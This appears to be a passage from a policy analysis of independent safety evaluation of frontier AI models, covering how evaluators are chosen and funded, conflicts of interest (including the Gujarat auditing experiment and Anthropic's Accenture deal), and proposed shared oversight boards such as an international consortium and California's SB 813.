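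Those drawbacks are the first argument for keeping testing voluntary. The White House said in June that oversight of every new model would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Londoño's worry about the NSA director applies even more to an official who could forbid a release, and the treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes that worry hard to dismiss. The tests are also immature, so a legal pass mark would either block harmless models because of false alarms or give dangerous ones official approval.

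Voluntary testing also has a better record so far than its critics tend to admit. CAISI and the AI Security Institute have tested unreleased models with safeguards removed, and such testing depends on willing engineers as well as formal permission. The EU has had legal power since August but has mainly used it to send letters. However, four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the companies may have cooperated with CAISI because they feared legislation, as The Next Web argues. It adds that the administration's preference for light regulation makes the threat of legislation less credible. If so, voluntary access could shrink once companies no longer expect a law.

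A law can require access for testing without giving anyone a veto over release, though the two sides often argue as if mandatory testing meant needing permission to release. Article 92 works roughly this way, and so does the FRONTIER Act outside emergencies. Most of the objections from the White House and the Cato Institute concern who decides what may be released, so they carry less weight against a duty to let qualified people examine models. That duty would close the loophole that worries Sexton most, in which a company with bad news about its model keeps it away from testers.

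Requiring access still has drawbacks. Security staff would have to prepare for visitors they hadn't chosen, and a company that cooperates only because it must can provide an account and a week of testing, then leave the evaluators to work out the rest themselves. The METR pilot at Anthropic worked partly because employees were willing to explain how the systems fitted together. A government also needs people who can use the access it demands. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, more than six times its present budget, whichever system Congress chooses.

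## Who chooses and pays the evaluator, and how conflicts of interest are handled

A law can give outsiders the right to examine a model and still let the developer choose which ones do it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its own licensed assessor, and companies that sign the EU Code find their own evaluators. Voluntary testing usually works the same way. When a developer picks and pays its evaluator and can pick another one next time, the evaluator has an incentive to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks for it.

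An evaluator that hopes for repeat business from a company can lose money by criticizing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator charges $500,000 for a test and hopes for four more contracts at the same price. If a harsh report makes the company 30 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere, it costs the evaluator an average of $600,000 (30% of $2 million), which is more than the fee for the test. Brundage and colleagues point out that banning fees that depend on the result would not remove this pressure. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, and they attribute the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis to competition for clients.

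A developer may also choose the individual evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the teams it agreed to host in November, and that the four organisations got very different amounts of time and access. Vetting people has a security purpose, but a company could also use it to keep out a researcher known for harsh reports. The magazine has a conflict of interest too, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

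### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives change what auditors report comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. The experiment ran for two years, and the new system had four parts:

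- each plant got an auditor at random;
- the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so incentives probably explain more of the difference than character does. The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

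Pressure to keep clients probably biases AI evaluations in the same direction. If auditors will alter a smoke reading to keep a client, AI evaluators likely feel some pressure too when judging something much vaguer. The effect is less likely to be the same size. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results, and any bias would more likely affect what they choose to test or how gently they word a conclusion.

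The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements contributed most to the result. This matters because the repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in AI evaluations. Two competent evaluators can get different scores from the same model because they prompt it differently, so a gap between their scores doesn't prove that either was lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor could repeat an audit with equivalent access, but this would add a lot to the cost.

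Drawing at random from all evaluators would also waste scarce skills, since it might send Apollo Research's specialists in deceptive models to run a biology test. Drawing only from those qualified for the particular risk would avoid this, though some risks may have only two or three qualified evaluators. In Gujarat, the plants answered to a regulator that could punish them, which gave them a reason to clean up once the reports became honest. But a developer in a voluntary scheme could ignore an honest report and leave the scheme.

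### Conflicts that have nothing to do with a fee

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to its next model, and METR has admitted feeling that pressure with OpenAI. A single project can also occupy much of a small organisation's staff. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, while Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Apollo had only 15 to 20 staff. Unless it has grown a lot since then, about a third of its staff will be working on one company.

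The developer also employs the people whom evaluators need to hear from. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may become more careful about what they say to evaluators.

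An evaluator's other business with the developer can create a stronger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. A firm that also sells consulting to an AI company, or helps customers install its products, could lose much more than the evaluation contract by publishing a critical report.

Investments create a similar problem. Many people who understand frontier models hold shares in a company that makes them, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. This rule can be hard to follow because most frontier developers are private, so former employees may not be able to sell their shares at short notice. Auditors may also own a small stake through an index fund without having chosen it.

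People also move between AI developers and evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Guidelight, an AI evaluation organisation whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also objects to overlaps among evaluators, such as a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce, another of the groups that OpenAI chose. An evaluator might be lenient with a future employer, and one group might hesitate to contradict another if the same person has helped to run both.

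Bak-Coleman's larger complaint is about shared donors. He argues that much of the field grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made risks from advanced AI one of its main causes. Shared funding doesn't obviously make evaluators lenient, and donors who fear AI may prefer alarming results, but it could narrow the range of risks they study. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that the outside evaluators working with leading developers seemed to study only extreme risks and to neglect other large-scale harms. Bak-Coleman shows that many of these organisations are closely connected, but this is not evidence that the connections changed a particular finding.

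Governments also have a conflict of interest, because they want to know whether models are dangerous but also want the investment and growth that AI companies bring. CNBC describes President Trump as unwilling to slow an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. A government may therefore have reason to welcome a reassuring result from its own evaluators. It may also welcome a damaging result about a company it dislikes.

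### Who could choose the evaluator

Letting the developer choose the evaluator is quick, and the developer knows which skills are needed to evaluate its systems. The alternatives limit or remove that choice.

**A regulator** could appoint the evaluator, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, so that the company can't shop around for a lenient one. However, the regulator has to know enough about the field to choose well, and its own political interests affect the choice. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) proposes a milder version, in which a public body acts as a broker and negotiates access to the model for the evaluator. The evaluator would then depend less on the company's goodwill. The public body would also see the contract and could notice if an important risk was missing from it.

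**An accredited list** lets the developer choose only among evaluators that an authority has approved. In 2025 the nonprofit Fathom proposed a version of this, in which governments would license independent verification organisations to check whether companies meet safety criteria. Fathom later helped draft the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that Anthropic and OpenAI had supported. One sets up a framework for verification organisations, and the other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

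A registry helps show who offers audits, and a licence can keep out incompetent firms, but a developer can still pick the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies on US stock markets. Thurnherr and colleagues favour a lighter kind of accreditation, in which a public body endorses good evaluators but doesn't stop others from working. This keeps a small field from losing more people, but gives the endorsement less force.

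**An intermediary** could assign the work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and evaluators, which would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer applies to the consortium before training a powerful new model.
2. The consortium decides, mainly from the computing power involved, whether the model will be at the frontier and so needs the most cautious evaluation.
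3. It divides the tests among several evaluators according to their strengths, using only those with accreditation for the risk in question.
4. Each evaluator does its share for a fixed price and reports whether it would approve or reject the model.

The fixed prices are meant to stop evaluators from winning work by offering a cheaper and weaker test, and to let the consortium raise the price for a risk that too few of them cover. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of accreditations for each risk, so that evaluators compete on quality to get one. This works only if the consortium can recognise quality, which is difficult when much of the work is a search for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Prices set too low would also encourage rushed tests. In the US, competing organisations that agree on prices may break antitrust law, even if they are nonprofits, so the plan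 would probably need an exemption or a legal mandate.

The consortium might also hide the evaluators' identities from the developer, so that evaluators don't lose future work by rejecting a model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt this would work, because evaluators would have to hide their specialties and people in the field already know each other. Someone at OpenAI who received an anonymous report on how long a task its model can complete would probably guess that METR wrote it. Anonymity is impossible if the evaluators work in the developer's office. It also conflicts with other safeguards. The AEF-1 standard calls for disclosing the evaluator's identity, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings.

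### Who should write the tests

A fair choice of evaluator is less valuable if an interested party wrote the test. Thurnherr and colleagues set out criteria for choosing who should write it. They first identify who is capable, which requires knowledge of the subject, technical skill, money, enough access to a model and, for some topics, a security clearance. Among the capable candidates, they then look for one that is fast and independent enough for the risk involved. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, they ask whether a public body could tell that the test didn't work, and how long that would take.

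Their examples show how the answer changes with the test:

| Test | Main considerations | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, with near-complete access to the model | Classified information, deep access and very high stakes | Government institutes |
| Whether a model helps with biological weapons by using unclassified information, in an uplift study | Rare expertise, but no need for secrets or special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers |
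| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, in black-box tests | Expertise both inside and outside government | The same |

Developers appear in the last two rows only if others can verify their tests. This condition is sensible because it lets the public benefit from a company's expertise without relying on its honesty. Thurnherr and colleagues say their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every case, and it doesn't specify how much independence to give up for speed. That choice is hard when a company expects to release a model next month and only its own staff can write the test in time.

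### Who could pay

Choosing an evaluator and paying for it are separate decisions, so a regulator could pick the evaluator and have the developer pay. Brundage and colleagues say that AI evaluators mostly rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers. The table lists both funding sources and the main alternatives.

| Source of money | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Quick to arrange, and the company that creates the risk pays | The evaluator may fear losing the next contract |
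| A levy on all developers, held in a pool | No single company controls the evaluator's income | Someone has to collect and distribute the money, and the industry may lobby them |
| Public money | The evaluator doesn't need income from companies | Politicians can cut the budget if they dislike the findings |
| Donations | Evaluators can refuse company money | Donors have interests too, and can stop giving |
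| Insurers | An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | It may care little about damage beyond what its policies cover |

A levy looks like the best of these for routine testing. It is the closest to the central pool in Gujarat, and Brundage and colleagues say that even a small levy could fund a large expansion. If six developers each paid a hypothetical $10 million a year, the pool would be four times CAISI's present budget. However, a levy without independent selection would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators would still want developers to choose them.

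Public money suits tests that involve state secrets, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry that governments would threaten to cut funding to influence decisions. They point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state contributes according to the size of its economy but has one vote. Some larger contributors have tried to get more influence but have mostly failed. A similar formula could protect an international evaluator, though its findings could threaten a member state's most valuable companies, which physics experiments rarely do.

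There is little evidence on how well most alternatives to direct fees work, so Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model. In January 2026 they called for progress towards an alternative by the end of the year. Anthropic has since said that it prefers pooled or government money in the long term, but no such pool exists yet.

### Safeguards and what they cost

When evaluators can't avoid a conflict, they can at least disclose it. Charnock and colleagues, who wrote the main proposal for embedded assessments, point to the PCAOB's Rule 3526 as a model. Before taking on a client, and every year afterwards, an audit firm has to do three things:

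1. describe in writing every relationship that people could reasonably think affects its independence;
2. discuss what effect those relationships might have;
3. confirm in writing that it is independent.

The audit firm reports to the client's audit committee, the directors responsible for the company's accounts. Securities and Exchange Commission rules define which financial, employment and business ties destroy independence, so an auditor can't excuse a forbidden relationship by disclosing it. AI evaluation has no equivalent of these SEC rules. Disclosure to a frontier developer's board alone would probably not be enough either, because the public and the government also rely on the report. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

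The nearest thing to a list of forbidden ties is an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of evaluation organisations, and more than 100 people signed the letter. It says that an embedded evaluator should not:

- belong to a frontier AI company or be under its control;
- have other significant commercial business with the company;
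- accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Evaluators should disclose and reduce other conflicts and keep editorial control. The letter also asks companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ, which makes it harder for one lenient evaluator to determine the overall assessment. The letter doesn't forbid a developer from paying its evaluator a flat fee, so the evaluator could meet all three conditions and still worry about its next contract.

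Limiting how much of an evaluator's income comes from one client would reduce that worry. In other industries, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this is too strict for frontier AI. Even an evaluator whose income came equally from six developers would exceed the limit, with almost 17% from each. It could stay below the limit by taking on other clients or other kinds of work, but this would create new conflicts.

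Rotation and cooling-off periods make the shortage of evaluators worse. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff, accounted for many of them. If Apollo had to replace its six people at OpenAI with a fresh team, it would have to assign another third of its staff. One compromise is to let recent employees of AI companies work on a narrow technical part of an audit while someone without such ties leads it. The leader could be a figurehead, which is another reason to make leaders sign the findings.

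Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, and that disclosing and managing conflicts matters most. They are probably right for now, though people in the field have an interest in saying so. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues, and the Forum's conditions favour its nonprofit members over large consulting firms. The arguments may still be correct, but evaluators should not be the only people who decide what counts as independence.

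### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator shows how hard these rules are to meet. On 18 September 2026, the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture would test its models, their alignment and their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

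Accenture isn't part of Anthropic, and neither company has said that any payment depends on the findings. But Accenture doesn't appear to meet the second condition of the Forum's minimum standard. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so if Faculty reported that Anthropic's models were unsafe, it could hurt sales in other parts of Accenture.

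An income limit wouldn't detect this problem. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees are unlikely to come near 10% of its revenue, even if Faculty depended heavily on them. Regulators who adopt such a limit should consider applying it to the unit that does the evaluation as well as to the whole firm.

Anthropic has answered some of these concerns. It accepts that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators until a pooled system exists. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic will bring in other evaluators and Accenture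 will work for other developers. Anthropic also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

Using several evaluators is a safeguard, especially if the others have no business with Anthropic and can see the same evidence. Accenture's work for other developers would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but more dependent on the industry. Neither addresses the joint business group. Anthropic could do that by giving Accenture a narrow technical role and leaving the overall judgement to someone else, or by publishing how the two businesses are separated.

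### METR's refusal of payment

METR has taken the opposite approach and relies on donors. It told CNBC that it accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and Tom's Guide reports that METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

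METR's refusal of fees removes the most obvious reason to please a client, but critics now point to its other ties. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This answers the charge that developers pay METR, but not whether some of its donors have invested in a developer or work for one in a non-executive role. A public list of large donors and their stakes in AI companies would settle this better than a general assurance.

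METR also accepts non-cash help, such as the free computing credits it used for the OpenAI investigation. The credits gave METR no obvious profit, but the work would have been much harder without them, so an evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on a developer's non-cash support. Rule 3526 would be a good model because it covers any relationship that might reasonably affect independence, whether or not it involves payment.

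The refusal may also limit how much METR can do. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. $71 million is a large sum for a nonprofit of that size, but Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend an average of at least $200 million a year. METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own money for pilots at Anthropic. If developers pay the firms they choose while the nonprofits depend on donations, most of the new capacity could end up in firms that also do business with the developers.

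## Boards and committees shared between several parties

METR relies on donations and Accenture on fees, but both work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. A shared board of developers, evaluators and perhaps governments would take some decisions away from the individual developer, such as who tests a model, how good the tests have to be, or what should happen after an alarming result.

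So far each group has mainly organised among its own members. Developers have the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators have the AI Evaluator Forum, and government institutes have an international network. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. A useful proposal for such a structure has to specify who sits on the body, who appoints them, what they decide and by what vote, whether anyone must obey their decisions, and what happens to members with a conflict of interest. Most proposals leave at least one of these unspecified.

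### An international consortium

The consortium that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed in 2023 would accredit evaluators, assign tests and set prices. It would also write standards for tests and reports, advise regulators, and coordinate the response when a test revealed a dangerous capability. That response could be a joint pause, an idea from the researchers Alaga and Schuett. Developers would stop training, testing or releasing the model concerned and any others that might have the same capability.

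Both developers and evaluators could join, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that they should have equal rights. They suggest that members with no conflict of interest be active members, who make decisions and write standards. Anyone with a real or perceived conflict could be a passive member. The proposal doesn't list what passive members may do, though they would presumably attend meetings and comment.

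If the consortium considered a rule that every biology evaluation must last at least 20 business days, OpenAI, as a passive member, could explain how the delay would affect it but could not vote. The rule that members with perceived conflicts of interest cannot vote is harder to apply to evaluators. If hoping for access to a developer's next model counts as a perceived conflict, METR and Apollo Research would be passive members too, and the active members would mostly be academics and officials, many of whom have never run such an evaluation. The consortium could instead judge conflicts one decision at a time, so that METR could vote on the biology standard but not on who gets to test for loss of control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't define a conflict or say who would judge one. They also don't say whether governments would be members or who would appoint each member's representatives.

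They suggest borrowing CERN's two-tier system for making decisions. The main funders and states set general research objectives and budgets through a high-level committee, while a second body of researchers and other experts has substantial control over daily operations. In an evaluation consortium, the upper tier might decide how much to spend on biological risk, and the lower tier might decide which evaluator tests a particular model. This would stop funders from also choosing the evaluator.

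Some decisions, such as whether to call a joint pause, don't fit neatly into either tier. That decision depends on technical evidence that the experts understand best, but a pause could cost companies a great deal and affect whole economies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention CERN as only one option and don't divide the decisions between the tiers.

The lower tier would probably make the first decision about each new model, whether to class it as "frontier" or "fringe". A fringe model is still powerful but no longer near the limit of what AI can do. It would face equally strict tests, but evaluators would not have to keep searching for unknown dangers while the developer trained it. When a new generation of models arrived, the previous frontier models would become fringe models. A fringe classification would save the developer time and money, so this seemingly technical decision would attract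 lobbying.

The proposal's only voting rule is that the founding members would adopt the first set of standards by consensus. After that, the discovery of a dangerous new capability would trigger a revision. The consensus rule is hard to reconcile with passive membership, because a developer that has to agree to a standard has as much power over it as anyone else. Requiring developers' consent might still be justified, since a standard that no developer accepts would have little effect in a voluntary scheme.

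The consortium could not compel developers on its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that governments could require an evaluation by accredited evaluators before a model is released. Without such a law, the consortium could only withhold its approval. They compare the consortium to Quality Assurance International, which certifies organic food and can withdraw its label from a farm that breaks the rules. They point out that if one country lets in falsely labelled food, its neighbours can still keep that food out. But a dangerous model released in one country can do harm everywhere, so a certificate protects people only if a very large number of countries require it.

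Gruetzemacher and colleagues' best example of a body that includes those it checks is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency whose own auditors examine the aviation systems of its member countries. But those countries have signed a treaty, so the agency has more authority over them than a voluntary consortium would have over companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that their full plan may be too ambitious at first. The consortium could begin with a few willing evaluators and one willing developer, or with standards alone.

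### The evaluator's own committee

Evaluators can also cause harm, and ARC Evals, METR's predecessor, set up a committee to oversee that risk. Its document *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* explains that experiments meant to detect dangerous capabilities could do damage without proper supervision, and that publishing the full methods could help others develop those capabilities. ARC Evals accepted primary responsibility for avoiding such harm. It aimed to impose risks on society only when they were small compared with those from AI developers and justified by the benefits.

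ARC Evals appointed the committee's members itself. They were to advise it on the decisions and activities that could do the most damage, but they could not legally bind or represent it. If they thought ARC Evals was failing in its responsibility, they could criticise it publicly. The charter doesn't specify whether one member could do this alone or the whole committee had to agree, and it has no rule on members' conflicts of interest.

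ARC Evals' committee gave outside advice to one party, so it was not fully a shared board. Outside review has become more relevant since, because evaluators now run agents that can attack real computer systems. The AI Security Institute, for example, gave agents live internet access without telling them what they were allowed to do there. A reviewer who had read the plan beforehand might have noticed the missing instruction, while public criticism would have come too late to help. To prevent such mistakes, a committee needs to see plans early and have the power to delay experiments, which ARC Evals' committee lacked.

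It is unclear whether the committee still operates. METR dropped the name ARC Evals in December 2023, when it became a separate nonprofit, but the charter on its website still uses the old name. This is only weak evidence that the committee has stopped meeting, though an active committee would probably have updated its charter.

### Private bodies authorised by a government

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government authorise and supervise several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods for judging developers. A developer could opt in to oversight by one of these bodies. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models.

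Ball wants the private bodies to oversee companies rather than individual models, because models change constantly. They could therefore also examine a company's research practices and the models it uses only internally. Ball wants the bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with developers choosing between them, so the bodies would not have to agree or vote.

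Competition among certifiers could produce better methods, but it could also reward leniency. Factories in Gujarat that chose their own auditors got many falsely clean reports, and a developer seeking protection from lawsuits would have an even stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and gives the government authority over the certifiers. These measures would work only if the government could tell whether a low-cost method was lax.

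California considered a similar exchange in the first version of SB 813, the law on independent verification organisations that its governor signed in September 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 text, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which the state's attorney general would designate for three years at a time. Despite the name, essentially any organisation could apply, and none would have to bring several groups together on a board. Each applicant would submit a plan for certifying AI developers, which the attorney general could accept or reject but not change.

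If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court, except against a claim of intentional misconduct. This protection was broader than in Ball's proposal, which covered only misuse by customers. The committee's analysis warned that immunity reduces a company's reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear their own losses. People who had no part in choosing the certifier could therefore bear the losses caused by its mistakes.

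The rule on conflicts was also weak. The attorney general had to consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry, but the bill set no threshold, and each organisation would audit its own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified to do the work and counted itself among them. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal. These interests don't make the idea a bad one, but the bill's supporters should have wanted someone other than the organisations themselves to check their independence.

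Legislators weakened the protection within weeks. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), by May 2025 the certificate would have created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove in court. The next major change was closer to a shared board. By June 2026 the bill would have created a state commission of seven people, whose membership the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) sets out:

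- one person from an AI business with more than 100 workers and one from an AI business with fewer;
- an academic who had researched AI safety;
- a representative of civil society;
- a representative of workers' interests;
- the president of the state's accountancy board, or a delegate;
- the state's attorney general, or a delegate.

The governor would appoint the first five members to four-year terms. The commission would write standards, set the qualifications for auditors to become independent verification organisations, and set procedures for removing auditors who failed. The committee's account includes no voting rule and no rule on members' own conflicts of interest, even though the two business members might have to write standards for their employers. No seat was reserved for an evaluator.

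Both sides objected to the commission. Encode, an advocacy group, worried that a single branch of government would have too much influence over it, so the bill's author agreed to let the leaders of each chamber of the legislature fill one seat. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and all the other fields that use AI. It also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the commission's standards would be advisory or, in practice, mandatory.

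The final law has no commission. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A verifier may charge a developer market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the developer can't control the verifier's conclusions. The final law also drops the protection from lawsuits. A court may consider an audit as evidence but isn't bound by it.

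Only the working groups remain of the shared body. They must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, and they will advise the agency on standards and criteria. The law doesn't fix the number of members from each side or give them a vote on the outcome. The law is easier to defend than the 2025 bill because a public agency makes the decisions and developers get no immunity. But it doesn't give evaluators a right to access models, so developers could still decline to use even the best verifier in California.

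### Committees inside the companies

The bodies with the clearest power over a model's release are inside the companies that make the models. OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Gulf News reported that this came weeks after the company's top safety executive resigned and OpenAI effectively disbanded his team. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards and then report to the full board.

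OpenAI strengthened the committee that September. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, an unofficial copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, quotes the company as saying that the committee would oversee model launches with the full board and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Sam Altman was no longer a member, but the committee's members also sat on the company's board, so it wasn't clear how independent they were. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required the committee to remain part of the nonprofit that controls the company, with a chair who doesn't sit on the company's board.

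Unlike outside evaluators, directors can stop a release, and they don't need a new law to do it. But they have duties to the organisation they oversee, and neither evaluators nor governments have seats on the committee. Such a committee could be most useful to an outside evaluator as a place to take concerns that managers have dismissed. The evaluator's contract would have to let it contact the committee without asking those managers first.

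Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the Trust has five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect their own successors. They can choose and remove some of the company's directors, and the number they could choose was to grow over time to a majority of the board. The trustees therefore influence who runs the company but don't decide whether it releases a particular model or gives a particular evaluator access. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent, which limits the trustees' ability to push through decisions that shareholders oppose.

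Governance Intelligence reported in a 2026 headline that a former chair of the US Federal Reserve had joined Anthropic's oversight board, presumably the Trust. Someone who has run a central bank is used to making unpopular decisions under pressure. The trustees would still need someone to explain an evaluation's findings to them, and the company's own staff are the easiest people to ask.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also relies on company boards. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Having a committee could help by making particular directors responsible for reading the auditor's findings. But a company's board committee is shared only if outsiders have seats on it. The accord is also voluntary (President Trump called it "morally binding"), so a government has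 no legal remedy if a company's committee never meets.

### The designs compared

In the table, "open" means the published description gives no rule. The row for private certifiers combines Ball's proposal with the March 2025 version of SB 813 and labels details that apply only to the bill.

| Body | Who sits | Who appoints them | What they decide | Do decisions bind? | Voting rule | Rule on conflicts |
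|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International consortium (proposed) | Developers and evaluators, perhaps governments | Open | Who tests what, accreditation, standards | Only if governments require it | Consensus for the first standards, otherwise open | Members with conflicts are passive |
| ARC Evals' committee | People chosen by the evaluator | ARC Evals | Advice on its riskiest work | No | Open | Open |
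| Private certifiers | Staff of competing private bodies | The bodies, once the government authorises them | Whether a developer takes enough care | Only on developers that opt in | None between bodies | In the bill, each body audits its own independence |
| SB 813 commission (dropped) | Seven people from business, academia, civil society, labour and government | Mainly the governor | Standards and criteria for auditors | Unclear | Open | Open |
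| SB 813 working groups (law) | Engineers from rival AI companies, safety experts and others | The state agency convenes them | Advice on standards and criteria | No | Open | For verifiers, but not for group members |
| OpenAI's committee | Directors | OpenAI's board | Whether to delay a release | Yes | Open | Open |
| Anthropic's Trust | Five trustees | The existing trustees | Who fills some board seats | Yes, but shareholders can change the rules | Open | No financial stake in Anthropic |

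The bodies with the widest membership either can only advise or depend on a future law, while the two that can clearly bind a company belong to a single company. Nobody has yet combined shared membership with the power to stop a release. The voting rules column has the most blanks. Missing voting rules matter little for a committee that only gives advice, but a board with real power would need them before its first serious disagreement.

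### Objections to shared boards

The companies might come to dominate a board meant to supervise them. They have the most staff, the most money and the best knowledge of their own models, so they can send someone well prepared to every meeting. Passive membership would take away their votes, but they could still influence decisions by writing the drafts. Engineers from rival companies have some reason to expose each other's weak tests, but they all benefit from a standard that costs little to meet.

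Evaluators gain work from any rule that requires more evaluation, and if accreditations are limited, those who hold one benefit from keeping newcomers out. One of the people who wrote the consortium proposal worked at Apollo Research, which might compete for an accreditation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose that panels of experts without conflicts of interest award the accreditations, and that outsiders audit the consortium's openness. These precautions are sensible, but the shortage of independent experts would affect the panels too.

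Developers usually decide alone at present, so even a board with strong company influence might be an improvement, as long as the public doesn't trust the board more than it deserves. A company that refuses an evaluator by itself has to take the blame, but the same refusal from a board it dominates could look impartial.

A shared board may also be too slow. California's agency has until 2028 to publish its criteria, and a verifier's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after it is designated. If the agency takes that long, the first report won't be due before 2029, by which time developers will probably have replaced their current models several times. International bodies could take longer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and expects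 such institutions to take years or decades to build.

Some of this delay comes from writing rules, which a board can do before a particular model is ready. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international cybersecurity group that must adopt new standards quickly as threats change. An AI board could work similarly if its experts could update a test without asking every member. However, speed conflicts with the Chamber of Commerce's demand for wide expertise. The standards organisations that the Chamber prefers to a small commission draw on thousands of specialists over many years. A small expert group for urgent changes and a slower process for permanent standards would be a reasonable compromise.

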